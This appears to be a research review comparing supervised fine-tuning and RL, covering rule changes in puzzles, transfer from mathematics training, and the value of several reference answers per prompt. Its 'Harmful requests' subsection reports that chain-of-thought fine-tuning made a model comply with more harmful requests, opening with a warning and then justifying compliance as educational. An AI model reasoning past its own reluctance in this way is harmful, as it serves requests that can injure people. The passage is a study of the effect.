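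They first measured validity, which is whether a response obeys the stated rule. A Sokoban response is valid if it uses one of the permitted names, even for a bad move. A card response is valid if it gives the face cards their stated values and forms a legal equation, even if the total isn't 24. Validity started high, so the models could follow the new rules at first, but it dropped rapidly during SFT, with Qwen on the card game as a partial exception.

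Low validity doesn't show whether a model can still solve the puzzle. To test this, Lin and colleagues built "fake environments", where the prompt states the new rule but the scoring program still uses the old one. In the train example, the program would mark 15:45 as correct even though the new rule gives 16:45. A model that can still do the task but ignores the new rule passes in the fake environment and fails when scored by the stated rule, while a model that can no longer do the task fails in both cases.

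### Varying the rule in training

If the fixed rule causes the failure, varying it in training should help. For each Sokoban example, Lin and colleagues named the four moves with random words and gave the words' meanings in the prompt. For the card game, they trained with several sets of values for the three face cards, such as 8, 8 and 8 or 7, 8 and 9. Each example still paired a prompt with one short answer that contained no chain of thought (CoT).

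| Task and model | Training prompts | Trained rule | New rules | New rule stated, old rule scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, Qwen | Fixed | 98% | 0% | 93% |
| Sokoban, Qwen | Varied | 91% | 84–92% | 0% |
| Sokoban, Llama | Fixed | 92% | 0% | 90% |
| Sokoban, Llama | Varied | 91% | 85–91% | 0% |
| Cards, Qwen | Fixed | 61% | 23–25% | 1% |
| Cards, Qwen | Varied | 78% | 70–71% | 0% |
| Cards, Llama | Fixed | 71% | 0% | 68% |
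| Cards, Llama | Varied | 82% | 64–72% | 0% |

In three of the four cases, the model trained on fixed prompts solved almost as many puzzles by the old rule as it did in ordinary testing, and none by the new one. Qwen on the card game fits the hypothesis less well. It solved about a quarter of the hands under the new rule and almost none under the old one, so ignoring the new rule can't account for most of its errors. Training on varied prompts still nearly tripled its score.

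Varied prompts resolve the instruction-following failures for the values 5 and 7, as Lin and colleagues write, but not for the original test by Chu and colleagues. In that test, where the jack, queen and king count as 11, 12 and 13, Qwen scored 6% with fixed prompts and 7% with varied ones, and Llama scored 0% and 6%. The difficulty seems to be the arithmetic. When the face cards kept their trained value of 10 but at least one other number was between 14 and 19, models trained only on answers scored no more than 4%, with or without varied prompts.

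A penalty that keeps the model close to its starting parameters also helped, though less. In shorter runs, the strongest penalty raised Llama's scores on renamed Sokoban moves from 0% to between 48% and 67%, but lowered its score on the trained puzzles from 92% to 77%. This fits the evidence from validity that the model could already follow a stated rule before fine-tuning.

### Harder versions of the same task

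A model that follows a new rule can still fail when the puzzle gets harder. Lin and colleagues trained on 6-by-6 Sokoban grids with one box, then tested on 10-by-10 grids, on grids with two boxes, and on grids with both changes. In the card game, they tested hands with numbers from 14 to 19 and hands of five cards. Varying the rule in training either barely changed these scores or lowered them.

They then replaced the short answers with chains of thought from a different model, Qwen3-8B, which they had first trained with RL on each task. They sampled 16 responses to every prompt and kept the correct ones. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, including those under the changed card rule from the original test.

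| Training | Larger grid | Two boxes | Both | Numbers 14–19 | Five cards | Face cards 11, 12, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 64% | 35% | 19% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Short answers, varied prompts | 53% | 33% | 9% | 3% | 1% | 7% |
| CoT | 53% | 57% | 28% | 80% | 26% | 86% |
| CoT, varied prompts | 74% | 58% | 40% | 84% | 29% | 89% |
| RL | 34% | 36% | 10% | 69% | 22% | 80% |

CoT references made the largest difference in the card game. A short reference contains the formula but not the search that found it, and extra wordings of the formula wouldn't supply that search. The model therefore has to start writing a formula before trying any combinations. With CoT, it can try several and reject those that don't reach 24.

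The Sokoban results are more mixed. Training on short answers gave 64% on the larger grid, while training on CoT with fixed prompts gave 53%. Lin and colleagues take the lower scores on harder puzzles as a sign that the model relies on shortcuts, but some of the drop may come from harder puzzles needing more moves. A model that picks a good move 97% of the time and can't recover from a bad one will finish 86% of 5-move puzzles but only 63% of 15-move puzzles, even though it is equally good at choosing each move in both.

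CoT with varied prompts beat RL in every column for Qwen. For Llama, RL did better on five cards, at 37% against 23%, and worse on the other five tests. But the comparison is not as favourable to SFT as it looks:

- The Llama RL run on Sokoban solved only 43% of puzzles of the kind it had trained on, so its 2% on the hardest puzzles is mostly a sign that it hadn't learned the task.
- The table has no RL run with varied prompts.
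- The CoT references came from a model that had itself been through RL, so SFT was partly passing on what RL had already found.

The scores also come from the checkpoint with the best average across the original task, the changed-rule tests and the harder tests. A developer who could test only the original task might choose a worse checkpoint. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two tasks and two models, and that the findings may not extend to open-ended or creative writing.

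### One answer or one rule

Training on a single fixed rule probably causes most of the failure on changed rules, and extra reference answers would be unlikely to fix it. For a training hand of 5, 4, king and 7, where the king counts as 10, (7 − 5) × 10 + 4 and 4 + 10 × (7 − 5) are both correct. A formula that treats the king as 13 would be wrong for that prompt, so it could never be a correct reference. The model can learn that the king's value depends on the prompt only from prompts with a different rule. The Sokoban results support this, because varying the prompts raised scores from 0% to around 90% with one answer per prompt.

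Jin and colleagues argue that the single answer matters because SFT penalises correct formulas that differ from it, whereas RL rewards them, and that this helps RL restore what SFT has lost. SFT does penalise those formulas, but they didn't test the effect by varying the number of formulas per hand. Their argument also doesn't explain why a model would go on treating the king as 10.

Some prompts in the card game may have had more than one reference answer. Lin and colleagues drew their 10,000 training examples from a set of 800,000 that Chu and colleagues had built. The text prompts list four card ranks without suits, so under one rule there are at most $13^4 = 28{,}561$ different prompts, and each appears at least 28 times on average in the full set. If the solver did not always return the same formula for a prompt, models trained on the full set were trained on several answers to the same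 prompt and still failed.

A fixed rule isn't enough to cause the failure, though. Chu and colleagues' RL runs used the same fixed rules as SFT, and accuracy under the new rules went up. With CoT references and fixed prompts, the two models in Lin and colleagues' study scored between 90% and 93% when the face cards counted as 5 or 7. The same kind of training gave scores from 21% to 80% on Sokoban with renamed moves. It isn't clear why CoT preserved accuracy so much better in the card game. The short answers in the card game also convert each card to a number before giving the formula, so writing out the values can't be the whole explanation.

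The number of answers may also have affected the CoT results, since keeping every correct response out of 16 could give a prompt several references. Isolating this effect would require an experiment that keeps the rule fixed and changes only the number of references per prompt. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the number of answers per prompt in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* and found that more answers brought SFT close to RL, but they tested transfer from mathematics to other kinds of reasoning, not to changed rules.

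## Transfer to other subjects and kinds of task

Fine-tuning a language model on mathematics with one answer per prompt can make it either better or worse at both programming and science. In the most detailed experiments, a capable base model improved at both subjects after several passes over long, correct solutions. A much smaller model trained on the same solutions mainly learned to write long answers.

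### Copying ChatGPT's style

In 2023, many developers were fine-tuning open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some claimed their models nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested this claim by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters for one epoch on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations and answers. Crowd workers judged about 70% of the models' outputs to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

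The models copied the style closely. The last column of the table compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, which gives a rough upper limit on similarity.

| Similarity to a ChatGPT answer | Before fine-tuning | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone | 57% | 98% | 98% |

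The models' factual knowledge didn't improve. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter model fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Scores on coding and general knowledge tests didn't improve either. When Gudibande and colleagues instead trained the model on about 6,000 short factual questions and answers, its Natural Questions score rose to 27%. The scoring may partly explain both changes, because it required an exact match with a short answer. A model that has learned to write paragraphs can lose marks even when its answer is correct, and training on short answers avoids this problem.

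The model learned style more easily than facts from this kind of training. Thousands of ChatGPT's answers contain lists and summaries, so training repeatedly pushes the model toward them whatever the prompt. A fact about one actor may appear in one answer or none, and it doesn't help the model answer a question about another actor. Extra answers to the same prompts would have had the same limitation. A larger base model helped much more than additional ChatGPT data did.

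### Mathematics-only training with SFT and RL

A method of reasoning might carry over to new subjects better than a fact does. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested this by training Qwen3-14B-Base only on mathematics problems. For SFT, the larger Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept only those with correct final answers. They made one version of the SFT data with Qwen3-32B's "thinking" mode, which reasons at length before answering, and another with its ordinary mode. For RL, the 14B model got a reward for a correct final answer.

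| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 28% | 30% | 46% |
| SFT, long reasoning | 50% | 45% | 21% |
| SFT, ordinary solutions | 32% | 44% | 29% |
| RL | 54% | 51% | 53% |

Each figure is the mean of four test scores. The published mean for RL on other reasoning is 60.0%, but the four scores average 51.0%.

SFT raised the average score on other reasoning tasks, but the effect varied by subject. With long reasoning, accuracy on a planning test rose from 11% to 69% and science scores rose by 13 points, but programming scores fell from 30% to 22%. Performance fell most on tasks that need little reasoning. On IFEval, which uses a program to check whether responses follow explicit instructions, accuracy fell from 69% to 42% after SFT, whereas after RL it was 70%.

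Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 existing models and found that those trained with RL consistently transferred better. They measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain in another group of tasks by the average relative gain in mathematics. This ratio can mislead when the mathematics gain is small. The model trained on ordinary solutions gained 18% in mathematics and 134% in other reasoning over the base model, so its ratio is 742%. The RL model did better at both, but its ratio is only 80%.

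To explain the difference, Huan and colleagues looked at which words fine-tuning had made more or less likely. When asked to write a resignation email, the SFT model produced 158 tokens whose ranking had changed since the base model, while the RL model produced 14. The SFT model's 158 included "Hmm", "Alternatively" and six instances of "Wait", so it had carried habits from mathematics solutions into a task that didn't need them.

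However, the size of the shift in a model's internal representations is a poor predictor of how much its performance suffers. On tasks that need little reasoning, the average shift was 38.2 for SFT with long reasoning and 36.9 for RL, but the models scored 21% and 53% respectively. SFT on ordinary solutions produced a shift of 113.7 and a score of 29%.

### The dip and the recovery

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that such experiments can stop too early. They trained the same base model for 8 epochs on 20,480 mathematics problems, each with one CoT solution of up to 16,384 tokens. Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions and a program checked the final answers. The table shows averages over three runs. AIME24 is a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

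| Test | Base model | ¼ epoch | 1 epoch | 4 epochs | 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 14.7% | 24.3% | 48.3% | 61.3% | 66.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5% | 15.5% | 42.0% | 53.3% | 54.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 41.8% | 29.3% | 46.1% | 60.0% | 63.4% |
| IFEval | 64.2% | 35.6% | 58.2% | 65.9% | 68.4% |
| Tokens per GPQA-Diamond answer | 1,000 | 23,300 | 17,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 |

After one epoch, the model was much better at mathematics, slightly better at programming and science, and worse at following instructions. By the end of training, it was better at all four than before training.

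The early dip probably comes more from unfinished answers than from forgetting. Responses had a limit of 32,768 tokens and averaged 23,300, so many must have hit the limit before reaching a conclusion. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge across many subjects, accuracy fell from 61.8% to 40.8% after 20 updates, then rose to 69.5% after another 20. Twenty batches of mathematics solutions are unlikely to have retaught the model that much about other subjects.

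Stopping early can't explain everything that Huan and colleagues found. Programming scores rose by about 5 points in a separate one-epoch run by Ren and colleagues, but fell by 8 in the earlier study. The difference is even larger on HaluEval, which tests whether models can tell if a given answer contains false information. Accuracy rose from 55% to 76% in the one-epoch run, but fell from 36% to 2% for the long-reasoning SFT model in the earlier study. HaluEval's questions have yes-or-no answers, so a score of 2% suggests that the scoring program often failed to find an answer in the response. Even without HaluEval, the fall on IFEval would remain.

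The dip and recovery also occurred with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, and with programming problems instead of mathematics. Not every model recovered fully. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B improved from 32% to 50% on GPQA-Diamond, but its IFEval score started at 55% and ended at 42%.

### Repeated examples and wider coverage

Ren and colleagues compared runs of 640 updates each (the first three rows of the table) to separate the effect of repetition from that of longer training. The other rows come from a test of how far they could push the training before it did harm.

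| Training run | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 examples, 8 epochs | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| 2,500 examples, 8 epochs, small batches | 61.7% | 51.7% | 59.9% | 63.4% |
| 20,000 examples, 1 epoch, small batches | 48.0% | 45.4% | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| 16 epochs, falling learning rate | 68.7% | 58.0% | 63.3% | 65.6% |
| 16 epochs, constant learning rate | 64.7% | 54.7% | 62.3% | 60.9% |
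| 16 epochs, constant and doubled learning rate | 37.0% | 30.9% | 49.7% | 49.5% |

The second and third runs used batches of 32, so they processed the same number of examples, counting repeats. Training on 2,500 solutions eight times scored 14 points higher on AIME24 and 13 points higher on GPQA-Diamond than training on 20,000 solutions once. This agrees with what Kopiczko and colleagues found about repetition in long-CoT training. Ren and colleagues credit the first run's lead over the second to its more varied data, but the first run also used batches of 256 and so processed eight times as many examples.

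Repeating the same answer eight times gives a model more opportunity to memorise it, but here the repetition improved performance in other subjects. Ren and colleagues don't report the loss on held-out solutions, so it isn't clear whether any of the runs reached over-memorisation.

Doubling the number of epochs did little harm when the learning rate fell during training, but instruction-following suffered when the rate was constant. At twice that constant rate, the model did well for the first four epochs, reaching 51% on LiveCodeBench, then declined until it was worse at programming than the base model. Its answers also grew longer again. The number of epochs therefore matters less than how strongly each one changes the model, as Ruan and colleagues found with their learning rates.

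### What the answers contain

Ren and colleagues next kept the training schedule fixed and changed the training data. Three of their four training sets used the same mathematics problems. The first had the checked CoT solutions, and the second had the same solutions with the thinking removed, leaving only the final explanation and answer. The third had human-written solutions from the NuminaMath collection, which are usually short and sometimes skip steps. The fourth set had long CoT solutions to Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B-Base.

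| Training answers | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% |
| Checked solutions with CoT | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Same solutions, thinking removed | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| NuminaMath | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown with CoT | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

Training on NuminaMath lowered the programming score by 17 points, while training on short solutions from Qwen3-32B raised it by 3. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the answers. But the answers also came from different sources, and Qwen3-32B's phrasing is probably closer to what the model being trained, also a Qwen model, would have written. Training on complete, checked solutions written by people would help separate the two explanations.

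Countdown contains no science or programming, so the gains in those subjects must have come from something more general than subject knowledge. Its solutions consist of trying a combination, checking the total and going back if it is wrong. The model also learned to write longer answers, about 4,000 tokens each on GPQA-Diamond compared with the base model's 1,000. Longer answers are partly a change in style, but they also give the model room to use a method, so this experiment can't fully separate style from method.

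Three training sets contained the same mathematics problems, with one answer per problem. When Qwen3-32B solved a problem correctly more than once, Ren and colleagues kept one of its solutions at random. Training on these sets produced programming scores from 20% to 55%. Having only one answer per problem therefore doesn't prevent transfer, and it can't explain why one set transferred much better than another.

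These results don't show that one answer per prompt is as good as several, because Ren and colleagues never trained on several. A long CoT solution can contain more than one approach. A solution to the train problem might add 95 minutes to 14:10, then check the result by adding an hour and then 35 minutes. Training on it would show the model two routes to 15:45, even though the dataset counts it as one answer.

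### Verbosity in weaker models

The same CoT solutions had very different effects on base models of different sizes. The table shows scores before and after 8 epochs for four Qwen3 models. MATH500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| Parameters | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | Tokens per GPQA-Diamond answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 59% → 56% | 9% → 7% | 14% → 9% | 28,200 |
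| 4 billion | 71% → 86% | 21% → 24% | 15% → 38% | 18,800 |
| 8 billion | 77% → 90% | 29% → 31% | 38% → 49% | 14,000 |
| 14 billion | 78% → 95% | 38% → 55% | 42% → 63% | 9,000 |

On one number theory problem, the smallest model found the right candidates early. It then repeated dozens of times a line about checking 17, 53 and 71, until it reached the token limit. The largest model checked each candidate, confirmed the result by another method and gave the correct answer, 3. Ren and colleagues conclude that weaker models imitate the verbosity of long solutions, while stronger ones learn when to check a result or backtrack.

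The smallest model seems to have done badly largely because of the length of the solutions. After CoT training it scored 9% on GPQA-Diamond, far below what guessing would give, probably because it never finished many of its answers. When Ren and colleagues trained it on the same solutions without the thinking, it scored 27%, about the same as guessing. CoT training did improve its score on MMLU-Pro, from 22% to 34%.

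Some evidence suggests that stronger models learn to check their work. Ren and colleagues counted phrases associated with backtracking, such as "wait" and "let me recheck", and phrases associated with verification. In the 14-billion-parameter model's correct GPQA-Diamond answers, backtracking phrases rose from 0.4 to 9.2 per 1,000 tokens, and verification phrases rose from 3.3 to 6.1. But a model can write "let me check" without checking anything, as the smallest one did. The larger model's answers also became shorter and more accurate over the later epochs, which is more convincing evidence.

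Ren and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the smallest and largest models gave to the tokens of 11 training solutions. The words to which the larger model most often gave a much higher probability included "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait". Ranking words by frequency favours common ones, but the result still complicates the division between reasoning and replaceable wording that Liu and colleagues rely on. "Alternatively" adds nothing to the content of a solution, but it can mark the point at which the model abandons a method that isn't working.

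A model's size is only a rough measure of its strength. InternLM2.5-20B has more parameters than any of the four Qwen3 models but was weaker at mathematics to begin with. Training on Countdown raised its MATH500 score by less than a point, compared with 14 points for Qwen3-14B-Base.

### Harmful requests

The habits that helped with science also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues tested this with 300 such requests, using GPT-4.1 to judge whether each response fully complied. Qwen3-14B-Base complied with 20% of them before fine-tuning, 54% after training on the CoT mathematics solutions, and 23% after training on the same solutions with the thinking removed.

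After CoT training, the model often started its thinking with a warning, then justified answering anyway, for instance by treating the request as educational. An automatic search for phrases of this kind flagged 67% of its responses, compared with 31% after training without the thinking and 6% for the base model. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for a way around any obstacle, including its own reluctance.

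Better writing can't easily explain the rise in compliance, because the model trained without the thinking scored higher on the quality of its everyday answers. Self-justification and compliance are also strongly correlated across checkpoints (0.98), but both could have increased with training for some other reason.

Gudibande and colleagues' models changed in the opposite direction, producing less toxic text when trained on more ChatGPT data. ChatGPT often declines requests for toxic text, so its answers included refusals for the models to imitate. In both cases a general way of responding carried over to new prompts, and whether that was desirable depended on the training answers.

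### Difficult examples and other explanations

Short training, poor answers and a weak base model can each make SFT transfer badly, but some of these explanations fit a given experiment better than others. Gudibande and colleagues trained fairly weak models for one epoch, but more epochs would not have supplied facts missing from the data. Huan and colleagues used a capable base model and solutions with correct final answers, so short training and problems with scoring are more plausible explanations of their results than poor answers or a weak base model.

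The difficulty of the training examples may also affect transfer. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) starts from a common form of RL in which the model attempts each prompt several times and training compares each attempt's reward with the average for that prompt. If the attempts are all right or all wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the prompt. RL therefore skips examples that are far too hard, while SFT trains on every example.

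To test the effect on SFT, Lu and colleagues sorted examples into easy, medium and hard, according to whether a model that accepts images got them right in all, some or none of eight attempts. They fine-tuned the model separately on each group, using equal numbers of examples. In image classification, training the 7-billion-parameter model on hard examples raised accuracy on ordinary photographs by 7 points but lowered it by 14 on artistic versions of the same kinds of object. Training on medium examples gave the same gain on photographs and raised accuracy on the artistic images by 1 point. The differences were much smaller when the task was to locate objects in a picture.

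Every group had one reference per image, so the number of references can't account for these differences, but wording could have contributed. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the label exactly, so the model may have recognised some "hard" images but called them by another name.

Lu and colleagues report that SFT without the hard examples transferred better than RL. It's less clear how far this applies to long mathematics solutions, because a worked solution, unlike a one-word label, can show a model how to solve a problem it couldn't solve alone. Difficulty also depends on the model. A solution manageable for a 14-billion-parameter model may be too hard for a 1.7-billion-parameter one, so a weak base model and difficult examples could be the same explanation.

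Results for RL vary just as much between experiments. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base with RL on the same problems they had used for SFT and for the same number of updates. The RL model reached at most 20% on AIME24, compared with 66% for the SFT model. Huan and colleagues used the same base model and got 56% from RL, slightly more than the 52% from SFT. In both studies, SFT used solutions by a larger model, while RL used many of the model's own attempts at each problem. Because both the source and the number of answers differed, neither comparison can show how much of the gap in scores comes from the number of answers.

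## One answer compared with several

Training on several reference answers per prompt helps a model predict answers it hasn't seen, but it doesn't always make the model's own answers more accurate. The clearest gain in accuracy comes from training on mathematics, where a model given about eight solutions per problem did better in other subjects than a model given one. On programming and science questions, two or three answers did about as well as one. For peer reviews and image captions, merging several answers into one worked better than keeping them separate.

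### What extra answers add

Suppose the train prompt has three references, "It arrives at 15:45.", "The arrival time is 15:45." and "At 15:45." Training then pushes the first-token probabilities towards about a third for each opening, whereas a single reference beginning with "It" would push the probability of "The" towards zero. The model is also trained to give the time after three different openings. But all three references give the same time, so the model can't learn from them how to answer for a different train.

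Training on several references is older than today's language models. *One Reference or Many?* (Chitale, Shetye and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in machine translation, where a single reference leaves out most of the good translations of a sentence. Zheng and colleagues (2018) found that several references improved both translation and image captioning, although captions that differed widely within a batch could disrupt learning. Khayrallah and colleagues (2020) produced extra references automatically by paraphrasing the original translation. For dialogue, where good replies differ much more, Zhao and Kawahara (2021) found that one reference wasn't enough.

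### Dividing a budget between prompts and answers

A developer with a fixed budget can buy new prompts or more answers to the same prompts. Amin and colleagues analyse this choice by asking how precisely a training set measures a model's average loss. Suppose the set has $N$ randomly drawn prompts, with $K$ randomly drawn answers to each. Another draw would give a somewhat different average loss, and for a model with fixed parameters the variance of that average is

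$$\frac{V_x}{N} + \frac{V_{y|x}}{NK}$$

$V_x$ is the variance, across prompts, of the model's average loss on all answers to a prompt. If that average is 1 for a question about trains and 3 for a request for a poem, the difference contributes to $V_x$. $V_{y|x}$ measures how much the loss varies among answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The difference in loss between two answers to the train question, "It arrives at 15:45." and "At 15:45.", contributes to $V_{y|x}$.

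Adding more answers per prompt shrinks only the second term, so a variance of $V_x/N$ remains even with unlimited answers. Adding prompts shrinks both terms, because each new prompt also adds an answer. Therefore, 200 prompts with one answer each do at least as well as 100 prompts with two answers each.

Extra answers can still be the better purchase, because a second answer to an existing prompt saves the cost of a new prompt. If a prompt costs $c_p$ and an answer costs $c_a$, a budget of $B$ pays for $N = B/(c_p + Kc_a)$ prompts. The variance becomes

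$$\frac{1}{B}\left(V_x c_p + V_{y|x} c_a + V_x c_a K + \frac{V_{y|x} c_p}{K}\right)$$

Only the last two terms depend on $K$. One grows with $K$ and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest at

$$K^\star = \sqrt{\frac{V_{y|x}}{V_x} \cdot \frac{c_p}{c_a}}$$

For example, suppose $V_x$ is 1, $V_{y|x}$ is 1.1, a prompt costs 10, an answer costs 1 and the budget is 1,100. The best $K$ is then $\sqrt{11}$, or about 3.3.

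| Answers per prompt | Prompts the budget pays for | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0210 |
| 3 | about 85 | 0.0162 |
| 10 | 55 | 0.0202 |

Three answers per prompt reduce the variance by 23%. With ten, the developer can afford so few prompts that most of the benefit disappears. If an answer cost as much as a prompt, the best $K$ would be 1.05, so a second answer would waste money. With variances like these, by this rule, several answers are better when a model writes them cheaply, and one is better when an expert writes each one. But if $V_{y|x}$ were nine times $V_x$, the best $K$ would be 3 even at equal cost.

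Amin and colleagues checked the rule in a simulation in which they knew both variances. With a budget of 400, a prompt cost of 4 and an answer cost of 1, the rule gave a best $K$ of about 5.3 answers per prompt. This was reasonably close to the simulation's result, where loss on new data was lowest at around 6 to 8.

The variance formula applies to a model chosen before anyone draws the data, whereas a trained model depends on its training set. Amin and colleagues also prove a bound for trained models, in which some terms shrink only with more prompts and others shrink with the total number of pairs. But the bound is an upper limit on the gap between training loss and true loss, so developers can't use it to predict how much improvement to expect.

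The formula also doesn't distinguish wording from content. If valid answers differ only in phrasing, $V_{y|x}$ can still be large. Extra answers will then still reduce the variance, but they might not make the model any better at working out when the 09:20 train arrives.

### Better predictions of held-out answers

Amin and colleagues then fine-tuned language models with LoRA on different numbers of randomly chosen answers. Their main dataset, Gold, has 800 training prompts containing general instructions, each with 64 candidate answers. Training on 16 answers per prompt instead of one lowered the reference loss of all seven models by 0.071 to 0.161. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had up to 8 billion parameters.

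They also compared one answer with two on four datasets, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Dataset | Kind of prompt | $V_{y \mid x}/V_x$ | Loss, one answer | Loss, two answers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | Competitive programming | 1.10 | 0.792 | 0.712 | 10.1% |
| Gold | Instructions | 0.75 | 1.556 | 1.515 | 2.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Instructions | 0.14 | 1.052 | 1.038 | 1.3% |
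| Nectar | Dialogue | 0.12 | 0.909 | 0.893 | 1.8% |

The two datasets with the most variation among answers improved the most, as the theory predicts. The other two are in the reverse of the predicted order, and four datasets are too few to establish a precise relationship. Each comparison added a second answer without reducing the number of prompts. The experiments therefore show that a second answer improves the fit to held-out answers, but they don't test whether spending the same money on new prompts would have helped more.

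All runs had the same number of updates, so the runs with more answers did not benefit from extra training. But the model saw each answer 16 times as often with one answer per prompt as it did with 16. Amin and colleagues call this design conservative because the runs with fewer answers make more passes over their data. However, Khan and colleagues and Ruan and colleagues both found that extra passes can worsen reference loss, so part of the improvement may come from repeating each answer less often.

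The sizes of the gains give some support to this explanation. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Gold, going from one answer to two lowered the loss by 0.041, and further doublings lowered it by 0.027, 0.026 and 0.021. If the gains followed the $1/K$ term in the variance formula, each would be half the previous one, and the last would be about 0.005. Comparing 800 prompts with two answers each to 1,600 prompts with one answer each would help test this explanation, because both sets would have the same number of different pairs and so the same amount of repetition.

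### How much the variety contributes

Even when each prompt in a training set has only one answer, the set can contain several answers to the same question, because some prompts reword others. This may explain why very large datasets often work well with one answer per prompt. To study this effect, Amin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, write a dataset of 1,000 tasks, each with four phrasings of the prompt and four answers to each phrasing.

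| Training data for each task | Reference loss |
|---|---|
| One phrasing, one answer | 1.691 |
| One phrasing, four distinct answers | 1.622 |
| Four phrasings, each with a near-duplicate answer | 1.630 |
| Four phrasings, each with a distinct answer | 1.616 |
| Four phrasings, four answers to each | 1.566 |

In Amin and colleagues' results, four phrasings lowered the loss by 0.061 with near-duplicate answers and by 0.075 with distinct answers. Distinct answers therefore account for only about a fifth of the improvement, and the difference of 0.014, measured on 100 test tasks, may be partly due to chance. The paper concludes that extra phrasings can replace extra answers only when the phrasings come with distinct answers, but these results suggest a weaker conclusion.

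It isn't clear what produced the other four fifths. The near-duplicate answers came with four different phrasings of the prompt, so the model may have benefited from the varied prompts, from the small differences between the answers or from seeing each pair less often. Training on one phrasing with four near-duplicate answers would rule out the varied prompts. On a separate measure of similarity between the model's answers and the held-out references, training on near-duplicates did as well as training on distinct answers (0.714 against 0.712).

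### Better fit without better answers

A lower reference loss doesn't mean the model's own answers are right more often. On CodeContests, Amin and colleagues could test this directly by running the programs the models wrote.

| Answers per prompt | Reference loss | Solved at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.792 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.712 | 17% |
| 4 | 0.699 | 13% |

The loss kept falling, but the share of problems solved rose and then fell. These changes amount to three or four of the 100 test problems, which could easily be chance. Training on two reference answers per prompt instead of one made almost no difference to the success rate on a single attempt, which was 4.13% with two answers and 4.19% with one.

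On Gold, the quality of the answers may even have fallen. Amin and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each test prompt and recorded the highest score from a reward model. These scores averaged 10.63 after training on one random reference answer per prompt and 8.30 after training on 16. One explanation is that small and fairly weak language models wrote the reference answers, as Amin and colleagues point out, so a model that predicts those answers better may be learning to write worse ones.

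More references didn't make the model's answers more varied either. The average difference in meaning among its 16 answers was 0.301 after training on one reference per prompt and 0.287 after training on 16. This is some evidence against the view that training on a single reference makes fine-tuned models repetitive, although Amin and colleagues measured variety of meaning, not phrasing.

Which answer a developer keeps can matter more than how many they keep. When Amin and colleagues kept only the answer that the reward model scored highest, the average best-of-16 score was 13.04, well above the score for 16 random answers. The reference loss was also higher, at 1.602, because the chosen answers weren't typical of the dataset. Using the same reward model to choose and score answers could exaggerate this advantage, but the ranking of the runs changed little when a second reward model scored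 them.

Liu and colleagues tried three answers per prompt in a pilot experiment and found no clear benefit. Accuracy rose slightly on MATH-500 but fell from 34.1% to 33.5% on GPQA-Diamond. On IFEval, models trained on one or three answers per prompt followed instructions less reliably than the base model. Liu and colleagues conclude that varied answers push the model in conflicting directions and make training unstable.

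The pilot is weak evidence for that conclusion. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so a drop of 0.6 points is about one question. Training on several answers normally pushes the model in conflicting directions, and these pushes cancel out once the model gives each wording its share of the probability. Three answers per prompt also triple the data, so the result could depend on whether the two runs had the same number of epochs or the same number of updates. At most, the pilot shows that two more answers per prompt didn't help much on these tests.

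### Several solutions to each mathematics problem

The best evidence that training on several answers per prompt improves accuracy comes from a study by Hou and colleagues at ICML 2026. Researchers usually compare SFT and RL on the same prompts, but RL trains on many more answers. In this study, Qwen2.5-7B attempted each of about 17,400 mathematics problems eight times during RL, while ordinary SFT used one correct solution per problem.

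Hou and colleagues built SFT datasets with different numbers of solutions, taking one set of solutions from the larger Qwen3-14B and another from the RL-trained model. They trained the base model on each dataset and tested it on twelve benchmarks outside mathematics, covering subjects such as science, planning and everyday reasoning.

| Training | Solutions per problem | Average score on other subjects |
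|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 33.8 |
| RL | 8 | 43.8 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions | 1 | 34.9 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions | about 8 | 36.7 |
| SFT on the RL model's solutions | 1 | 38.7 |
| SFT on the RL model's solutions | about 8 | 43.7 |
| SFT on a mixture, 90% from the RL model | about 8 | 44.4 |

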